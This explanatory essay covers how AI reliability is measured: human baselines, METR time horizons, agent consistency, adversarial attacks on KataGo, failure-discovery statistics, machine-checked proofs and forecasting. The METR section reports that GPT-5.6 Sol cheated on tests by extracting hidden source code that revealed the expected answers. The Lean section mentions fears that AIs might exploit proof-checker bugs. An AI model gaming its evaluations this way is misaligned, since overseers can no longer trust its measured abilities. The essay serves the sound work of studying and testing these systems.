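GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, scored 92.4%, which is higher than all of these figures. The margin of error is about four points, so its lead over the highest figure could be chance, but the results don't suggest that it is less reliable at these tasks than a typical person. The next four models scored between 80.5% and 86.9% and could be more or less reliable than people.

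The result changes if the reference group is a panel. A majority of the four people answered each final seed correctly, because the researchers removed any seed where that wasn't the case. No model matches that perfect score, although a panel would also make some mistakes on new questions.

People and models also find different things hard. On the 315 candidate seeds, people were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and symbols (76%). Models averaged 83% on the final vision seeds and 98% on the mathematical ones. The two sets of questions differ, so only the order of the subjects can be compared, not the percentages. When a question asked people to list the capital letters in a sentence, three out of four missed a letter or added one. On the final exam, models did slightly worse on the seeds that all four people solved (89%) than on those that three solved (93%).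 People's sense of what is easy is therefore a poor predictor of which easy questions a model will get wrong.

Researchers could run the missing experiment simply by giving people all four questions in a family, repeating the questions some weeks later in a different order, and calculating family pass^k the same way for people and models.

### Longer tasks

Small error rates matter more when easy tasks are steps in a longer job. A system that gets each step right 97.8% of the time would complete only about 11% of jobs with 100 steps if its errors were independent and it never corrected them. Real systems catch some of their mistakes, so researchers have to test long tasks directly.

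METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures success on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in a human expert's time, on which it should succeed half the time. The model itself is usually several times faster. METR runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which with a logarithmic scale for length has this form:

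> chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

- *t* is the length of the task.
- *h* is the 50% time horizon.
- β shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve reaches 80%, and it can be far shorter than the 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. For GPT-6 Astra, *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Huxiu, gives 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%. If both pairs of figures are right, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold between the two models and the 80% horizon less than threefold.

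The Astra figures are uncertain because press reports disagree. METR updated its measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, says the update found that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, roughly three times the 12 hours Huxiu reported. The updated tests include longer tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

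Long horizons are hard to measure. METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it used before the update. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those runs were discarded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

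An employer might want to know a system's 99% horizon, but METR doesn't report one because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Estimates can be made by extending the curve METR fitted to much longer tasks, but they are unreliable that far from the data. Huxiu's two figures for Astra give about 19 seconds and GPT-5's figures give about 29 seconds, which doesn't show that GPT-5 was more dependable.

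A 50% horizon also doesn't mean the model has an even chance on every task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance on the mixed tasks was 50%, its pass^8 would be about 33%, compared with 0.4% if it had an even chance on every task. Errors here therefore cluster on particular tasks, as they do in Humanity's First Exam.

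METR's human times come mostly from people who completed the task, so a time horizon doesn't compare the model's success rate with a human one. Experts given a 12-hour programming task would sometimes fail it. Unless we know how often, we can't tell whether a model's 80% success rate is better or worse than theirs.

### Reliability at work

Evidence from inside AI companies suggests that agents are less reliable on real work than on METR's tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, whereas Huxiu's figures for Astra would predict success on about 70% of three-hour tasks. The agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software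 that runs finished models.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from the same OpenAI data, and similar data from Google, that forecasters have greatly overestimated AI's abilities. Naam compares the companies' internal 80% horizons with METR-style horizons extrapolated from capability indices. For matching models, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. In one of his comparisons, OpenAI's internal horizon comes to about 12 minutes.

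He is right that tidy tasks with automatic scoring make AI systems look more capable than they are, and METR says that agents do worse on messier work. But a ratio of 33 exaggerates the difference in reliability, because the 80% level is very sensitive to tasks that nobody could do. If a fifth of the jobs that employees give an agent are based on a mistaken idea or lack essential information, even a perfect agent would barely reach 80%. A fair comparison would need the success rate of human colleagues on the same requests.

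### Consistency, robustness and knowing when to doubt

Repeating a task under identical conditions tests only one part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows a wider set of questions from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill. It divides reliability into four dimensions, with 12 measures in total.

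| Dimension | Question | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | Results, choice of actions, order of actions, and use of time and money |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Success after tool failures, changes in data formats and rewording of the request |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to fail? | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines them |
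| Safety | How bad are its failures? | How often it breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

To measure consistency, they run each task five times and calculate (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes give 1, which means perfect consistency, while four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because they designed the measure to ignore ability. It should therefore be reported with an accuracy score.

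An agent that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't use its confidence to decide which tenth of the work to check. For that, the agent also needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on a cleaned-up part of τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants. Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most models handled broken tools well but were less reliable when a request was reworded, such as "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription". Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps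 because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

The study predates GPT-6 Astra and the other leading models of late 2026, and it used only one harness for each benchmark, so its measures may stay useful longer than its rankings. It compares models only with each other, not with people, who also misread reworded requests and feel sure of wrong answers.

Its overall score averages only the first three dimensions. The researchers treat safety as a separate limit because an agent that causes a disaster 1% of the time would still look excellent on an average. They also argue that the standard should depend on who checks the work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant to a programmer who reviews its code, but it may be unacceptable in a job where it issues refunds unsupervised.

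## Searching for failures, and when to stop

A reliability test repeats existing questions, so it can't reveal a weakness that nobody has thought of. Finding new weaknesses takes a search. If the search finds nothing, the system may be sound, or the searchers may not have been good enough. Research on Go shows how much a good search can find in a system that had looked invincible through years of ordinary use.

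### A bad player that beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free program far stronger than any professional, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. It also looks ahead, which researchers measure in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo:

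1. The adversary starts with an untrained network and plays many games against a frozen copy of KataGo.
2. When it looks ahead, it uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. It learns only from its own moves, because it is supposed to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. Once it wins often enough, the researchers give it a harder opponent, either a later version of KataGo or one with more visits.

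The adversary could see how KataGo's network responded to any position, but it had no access to the network's internal weights.

The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without lookahead. Its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when passing could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

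They repeated the search against the repaired program, this time using 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. The new adversary got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often didn't fall until one move before the capture. This "cyclic" attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

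The adversary is otherwise so weak that amateurs beat it. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. The researcher also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, which would normally make a professional almost unbeatable.

KataGo looks much stronger in ordinary play. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one in July 2026. Shin had a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points. He also had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). In the second game, Shin protected his lead by settling a large part of the board early. The two contests used different versions of KataGo and different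 time limits, but the best player in the world needed a head start to win, while a much weaker player who knew the trick could win even after giving KataGo one.

KataGo's average results are therefore weak evidence of how it will do against an opponent who searches for weaknesses. Suppose one opponent in a million uses the cyclic attack and always wins, while KataGo beats everyone else. Its average win rate is then 99.9999%, even though it loses to anyone who chooses the attack.

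Heavy use also doesn't replace a search for failures. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either weakness.

### Patching examples or removing the whole class

In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed its training so that 0.08% of practice games started from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits with a slightly different cyclic attack.

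In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's ongoing training on example positions. The second was nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest adversary, then training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against each finished defence.

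| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Example positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Example positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
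| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could recapture one, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the nine-round experiment almost always lost once KataGo looked further ahead. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that the 65% win rate against the December 2023 version fell to 27% when KataGo used 16 times as many visits. But finding a new attack often took much less computing power than building the defended program. The attacker that won 81% of its games used less than 5% as much as the program it beat.

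In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, KataGo's developer explained why the patches kept failing. Cyclic positions differ in the size of the ring, the state of the stones inside it and many other details, so the number of combinations is enormous. A person who understands the idea of a ring can defend against all of them, but KataGo rarely sees them when it plays itself, and what it learns from other fights doesn't carry over to them well enough. An adversary finds one or two of the weak combinations and keeps using them, so training against that adversary leaves most of the others unfixed.

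A similar thing happened with a program that corrects errors in quantum computers. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that retraining reduced successful attacks at a known weak point by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339. Researchers then trained a new attacker from scratch, and it found a different weak point.

The rule about passing was a better repair because it excluded every case of the mistake, including those the adversary had never tried. Developers can't usually write such a rule for a weakness like misreading pictures, but they can check whether a patch has removed the whole class of failures. They can test the patched system on new kinds of examples left out of training, and let a searcher adapt to it.

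Later work on Go has not fully passed that test. Ju, Wu and colleagues combined the two types of network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), and reduced the original cyclic adversary's success rate from 70% to 24%. But they started all 720 games from positions with a ring already on the board, and didn't train a new attacker against the combined network. KataGo has since released much stronger networks that use transformers, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*. The vision transformer was also vulnerable, so the change of design alone is no reason to think the weakness has gone.

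### Who searches, and with what

Access affects what a search can find. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) compares several ways to make a model that generates chess moves produce an illegal one:

- One attacker picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. It needs to see the model's probabilities.
- Another picks the move that causes the largest error in a reading of the board taken from inside the model. It needs access to the model's internal workings.
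- A third makes random legal moves and needs no special access.

The random attacker provides a baseline. If a clever search finds no more failures than random moves do, the search method didn't help. A search that finds no failures is also weaker evidence when done by outsiders who could see only a model's answers than when done by people who could examine its probabilities and internal workings, so a report should state what access the searchers had.

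AI can now do much of the searching. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) describes a questioner that learns by trial and error which questions about pictures a model will get wrong. It found 126 failures, while the best alternative method found 109, and its failures involved 11 skills that none of the alternatives had tested. It began with simple questions and moved on to more complex ones. It found some of the new skills only after it had exploited the model's basic weaknesses, so a short search would have missed them.

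A list of 126 failures still has to be grouped into failure modes. *ProbeLLM* (2026) splits its search between exploring new areas and looking more closely around failures it has already found, then groups related failures into patterns, each of which is a candidate failure mode.

Automatic searches also need a reliable judge. The picture questioner uses another AI model to check answers, and that model may misread the same pictures. People should check at least a sample of the reported failures and some of the answers the judge accepted. A program can calculate the perfect move in some Go endgames, and *Analysing KataGo* (2024) used such puzzles to measure how far KataGo falls short of perfect play. This kind of test can expose errors that no person would notice.

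KataGo's developer saw that once an adversary can win by exploiting one weakness, there is little pressure on it to find a second. Pay can cause the same problem with human testers. If they earn $100 for every wrong answer, someone who finds that a system can't read clocks can photograph 50 clocks and collect $5,000. Paying for each new type of failure would encourage a wider search, and a basic wage would keep people looking when failures are rare. Automated searches can also be designed to favor variety. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for a varied set of situations in which a program plays badly.

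It also helps to hire two teams that don't share their results. Suppose one finds 20 types of failure, the other finds 15, and 10 types are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's types, which suggests that it found about half of all types. Since it found 15, the total would be about 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five would still be undiscovered. This assumes that the teams search independently and that all types are equally easy to find. If both teams look in the same obvious places, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

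### No failures in a random sample

The simplest result to interpret is a random sample of tasks with no failures. If a system fails at a rate *p*, its chance of getting through *n* independent tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which gives a simple rule:

> If there are no failures in *n* random trials, the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

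For 300 trials, the limit is 1%. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, testers would need 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The rule applies only to the distribution the testers sampled. The defended KataGo won all 1,000 games against the adversary that had relied on early passing, so that adversary's true win rate was probably below 0.3%. The next adversary won 95.7% of its games against the same defended program at 4,096 visits.

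An overall limit can also hide a weakness in one area. If the 300 tasks cover 60 topics equally, each topic has only five tasks. Getting all five right is consistent with a failure rate of up to 45% on that topic.

The trials have to be independent, and the judge has to notice every failure. If developers fix the failures in one sample and then rerun the same tasks, the rerun doesn't count as a new random sample, even if the score is perfect. They need new tasks, and they have to report every sample they tried, because repeated testing will eventually produce a perfect score by luck.

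### The chance that the next failure is new

When a search does find failures, researchers can estimate how much it has missed by counting the types that have appeared exactly once. The method is called the Good–Turing estimate, after Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who developed it while breaking German codes in the Second World War:

> chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / total number of failures

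Suppose testers collect 200 failures and sort them into 50 types, 30 of which have appeared only once. The chance that the next failure will be of a new type is about the number of types seen once divided by the total number of failures, which is 30/200, or 15%. If every type had appeared many times, the estimate would be zero, and more searching of the same kind would mostly turn up familiar failures.

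This is a share of failures, not of tasks. If the 200 failures came from 10,000 tasks, the chance that the next task will reveal a new type of failure is 30/10,000, or 0.3%.

The estimate assumes that failures are independent draws from a fixed distribution. This is often untrue when the search learns as it goes. Wang and colleagues' cyclic adversary won about 973 of 1,000 games against the original KataGo. Counting all those wins as one type of failure would leave no type that appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new type would be zero. But different attackers later found a new type, the gift attack, on a newer version of KataGo.

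The estimate also depends on how testers define a type of failure. If 20 of the 30 types seen once are misreadings of different dials, merging them into one would leave only 10 types seen once and reduce the estimate from 15% to 5%. Testers should therefore agree on the categories before they see the estimate. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, and a type not yet seen may be the most harmful.

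### How long it takes to find a failure

Hassabis's test, in which experts should need a couple of months to find an obvious flaw, becomes measurable if testers record how long each search takes. They can then estimate the average time between failures as reliability engineers usually do, by dividing the total test time by the number of failures (*Practical Bayesian Analysis for Failure Time Data Best Practice*, a guide for defence testing).

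Suppose ten teams each search for up to 60 days, and each stops when it finds a failure. Four teams find one, on days 10, 20, 40 and 50.

- The four successful teams searched for 10 + 20 + 40 + 50 = 120 team-days.
- The other six searched for 6 × 60 = 360 team-days.
- The total is 480 team-days for four failures, or an average of 120 team-days per failure.

Leaving out the unsuccessful teams would give an average of 30 days and make the system look four times as easy to break.

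If a team takes 120 days on average to find a failure, and its chance of finding one is the same every day, the chance that it will find nothing in *t* days is e^(−*t*/120). This is the exponential model, which NASA (2023) uses for the lifetimes of electronic parts. A single team would find nothing in 60 days about 61% of the time, and half of all teams would find a failure within 83 days. Ten independent teams would all find nothing in 60 days less than 1% of the time.

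The same system would therefore usually pass Hassabis's test with one team and almost always fail it with ten. Anyone using the test has to specify the number of teams, their size and the number of months. They also have to choose between a criterion based on the average time to find a failure and a requirement that nobody finds one.

Four failures are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% range for the average is about 47 to 440 team-days per failure. If none of the ten teams had found anything, the rule of dividing by three would apply again, and the average would probably be at least 600/3, or 200 team-days.

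These calculations assume that the teams work independently, have similar skills, test the same unchanged system and agree on what counts as a failure. They also assume a constant daily chance of finding a failure, which is the most doubtful assumption. Searchers may use up the easy ideas in the first week, or they may improve with practice. If the four successes had come on days 1, 2, 3 and 4, the formula would give an average of 92.5 team-days. But if the daily chance were constant, the probability that the other six teams would all find nothing in the remaining 56 days would be only about 3%. It would be more likely that four teams knew a trick the others didn't, so testers should publish the individual times along with the average.

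### When to stop

Software testers face the same decision when they feed a program millions of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. *STADS* (2018) proposes using the Good–Turing estimate to decide when to stop. The estimate is the number of paths through the program's code that only one input has followed, divided by the number of inputs. In one example, the estimated chance that the next input would follow a new path fell from 7 in a million after 12 hours to 0.8 in a million after a day. An undiscovered crash would have to lie on a new path, so the chance that the next input will reveal one is no higher than the chance that it will follow a new path.

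Testers can set an acceptable level of remaining risk in advance and stop when their estimate falls below it. But as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out, that estimate applies only to attackers with similar or fewer resources than the testers. A company that searched for a week with public tools has learned little about what a well-funded attacker could find in a year. Testers should therefore search with at least the resources of the strongest attacker the system is likely to face.

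When to stop also depends on cost. If a team-day costs $5,000 and finding a failure takes 120 team-days on average, the next failure will cost about $600,000 to find. That may be too much for a service that recommends films, but reasonable for a system that prescribes drugs to millions of people.

Testers should choose the stopping rule before they begin. Otherwise they can stop after a week in which they happened to find no failures, or keep going until they find an embarrassing one. They also have to restart the count of search hours after a major patch or a new model, because hours spent searching the previous version are not evidence that the new one is sound.

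## Scoring work that no person can check

Most of the tests described so far rely on an answer key that people wrote. Experts make mistakes in these keys even on questions they can solve, and they can't write keys for questions beyond them. To score a system above that level, researchers need a way to check its performance that doesn't depend on human knowledge of the answers, such as games against an opponent, a proof-checking program or how events turn out. Without any of these, they can still look for contradictions among the system's answers, or ask judges who are weaker than the system.

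### Contests

Nobody has to know the best move in a chess position to see who won the game. The Elo system, which Mazeika and colleagues applied to freelance projects, turns the results of many games into ratings that predict how two players will do against each other:

> *E*_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400))

*R*_A and *R*_B are the ratings of players A and B, and *E*_A is A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. If A leads by 400 points, the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 91%. After each game, A's rating changes by a fixed multiple of the difference between the actual and expected scores. If the multiple is 20, a player 400 points ahead gains about 2 points for a win and loses about 18 for a defeat.

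Ratings can rank programs that are far stronger than any person. Suppose program X leads the world champion by 400 points, Y leads X by 400, and Z leads Y by 400. Z's expected score against the champion is 99.9%, so the champion might get one draw in 500 games. A match between Z and the champion would reveal little, but a match between Z and Y would soon show which is stronger, and nobody would have to understand their moves.

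Z's 1,200-point lead in chess is no evidence of how well it plays Go or does anything people do at work. A single number also can't describe players who beat each other in a circle, such as KataGo, the adversarial program that beat it, and the amateurs who beat that program. And most work has no rules that determine a winner. Researchers can still calculate ratings in much the same way from any paired comparisons, as LMArena does from votes for the better of two answers, but those ratings measure what the voters prefer.

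### Machine-checked proofs

A computer can check a mathematical proof in place of a human referee if the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Checking a step is much easier than finding it, so a simple program can check the work of a far more capable system.

The most important example so far is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released the proof found with Claude as 17 million lines of Lean. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to get through it. The community that maintains Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four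 checks:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge's code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Checking the axioms matters because an author could add the hypothesis itself as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which is one reason it helps that so many other people repeated them.

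The checkers can have bugs too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI might exploit one instead of producing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to, but still wrote a new checker, con-leche. Con-leche comes with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it can't accept a false proof, and it was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

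No checker can tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers solve *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a faulty version that allows zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would at least be noticed when nobody could prove the theorem. A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author had required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 2, the theorem would be true only because no such number exists, and the checker would accept a trivial proof.

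The Riemann hypothesis was a good case because nobody could have adjusted its formal statement to suit the proof. The statement was already in a public library, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it in print sixteen months before the proof appeared.

Other statements are much harder to check. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. According to the Xena blog, the meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. The proof is some evidence that the definitions are right, since the theorem would be false if the list left out a finite simple group. But it does not rule out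 a list that includes groups that don't belong.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, written by an internal model, on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. Such code would have exposed the error if it had covered the faulty step, but a paper can include some Lean code without having its theorem fully checked.

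About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. But Xena found that for around 38 of 290 theorems (about 13%), the code did not state the paper's main result, so counting every paper with code as a verified solution would overstate the total. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

### Problems that nobody has solved

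A benchmark can also consist of questions with no known answer. A model can't have memorised the solutions, and if it finds one, it has succeeded where everyone who tried before it failed. How much that shows depends on who tried. It may mean very little if two people once discussed the question on a website, but many of the best mathematicians of the past 167 years have tried to settle the Riemann hypothesis.

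*UQ: Assessing Language Models on Unsolved Questions* (Nie et al., 2025) tests models on 500 unanswered questions from the Stack Exchange websites. Other AI models screened the answers before people reviewed them, and the best model at the time passed the screening on 15% of the questions. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection avoids this screening by stating open problems in Lean, so a computer can check any proposed proof. People still have to check that each Lean statement matches the original problem. The Xena blog mentions a proposed entry for the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library.

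Results on open problems should be reported with the number of problems attempted. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model behind the 722 manuscripts had received about 4,000 problems. It solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. If OpenAI had tried only 400 problems, the same manuscripts would be evidence of a much more reliable model.

Benchmarks of unsolved problems are unfair to people, who score zero by design. Suppose mathematicians have solved 900 of 1,000 problems, and a system can solve 850 of those and 9 of the other 100. On a benchmark of the 100 unsolved problems, the system leads by 9 to 0, although people have solved 41 more problems overall. Humanity's Last Exam has the opposite bias, because its organisers removed the questions that models could answer. A fairer test would give newly posed problems to people and the system at the same time,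 with the same deadline.

### Outcomes

Sometimes a later real-world test can show whether an AI system's answer is right. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI achievements includes finding and confirming nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system that let a user gain extra privileges. A working attack proves that a flaw is real, even if every expert had overlooked it, but it doesn't show how many flaws the system missed. Experiments can settle scientific claims in the same way, but a trial of a new drug proposed by a system may take years.

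Forecasts are easier to collect in large numbers. Researchers often grade them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. *Epoch AI* notes that the questions concern events that haven't happened yet, so models can't have learned the answers in training. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that in October 2025 the best model was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101, and that superforecasters were still ahead.

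By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. However, the superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate from those.

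Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although superforecasters normally do better in teams. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound. A system that matches one superforecaster may still be worse than a team of them.

Its other main objection is that AI systems may copy the market. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it saw. Dominus (2026) examined the scores of 527 ForecastBench entrants and found that, after correcting for the number of tests, none had beaten the prices they were given. Without that correction, about 26 of 527 forecasters who were only as good as the prices would appear to beat them by luck at the usual 5% level. The superforecasters' median forecast didn't beat the prices either. The market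 questions are therefore a poor way to tell skilled forecasters from those who copy the market.

A live contest avoids an outdated baseline. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has its professional forecasters answer the same questions as AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores of a team of the ten best bots against the professionals. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

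| Season | Bot team's score per question | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result is close to a tie but doesn't prove the teams are equally good. Its *p*-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could be several points better. Narrowing the margin to one point would take nearly 40 times as many questions. Four of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

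On ordinary questions, the best AI systems are about as accurate as the best people. The evidence doesn't yet show that they are more accurate, but they are certainly faster. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) estimates that a model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take a skilled forecaster a week.

### Contradictions

Testers can find some errors without waiting for the outcome. Suppose a system gives a probability of 0.7 that a bill will pass and 0.5 that it won't. The two should add up to 1, so at least one is wrong. Someone who knows nothing about the bill can improve the forecasts by subtracting 0.1 from each:

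| | Squared errors for 0.7 and 0.5 | Squared errors for 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The bill passes | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |
| The bill fails | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The corrected forecasts have a smaller total error whatever happens to the bill. The original forecasts are therefore not efficient in Yudkowsky's sense, even relative to a person who knows nothing about politics.

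Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr developed this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They tested a chess program, language models that made forecasts, and AI systems that made legal decisions. The chess program gave opposite evaluations to positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 predicted that some sports records would get worse over time, which is impossible for a record. One AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's history. The chess result is the most striking because people could prove that a program far better than any person had made a mistake.

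Paleka and colleagues later automated the process in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). A program writes sets of logically related questions, and the researchers measure how much money a trader could make from contradictions in the system's answers. In the bill example, the trader would sell the system one bet for $0.70 and the other for $0.50, each paying $1 if it wins. Exactly one of them wins, so the trader makes $0.20 whatever happens. Forecasters with fewer contradictions also tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known.

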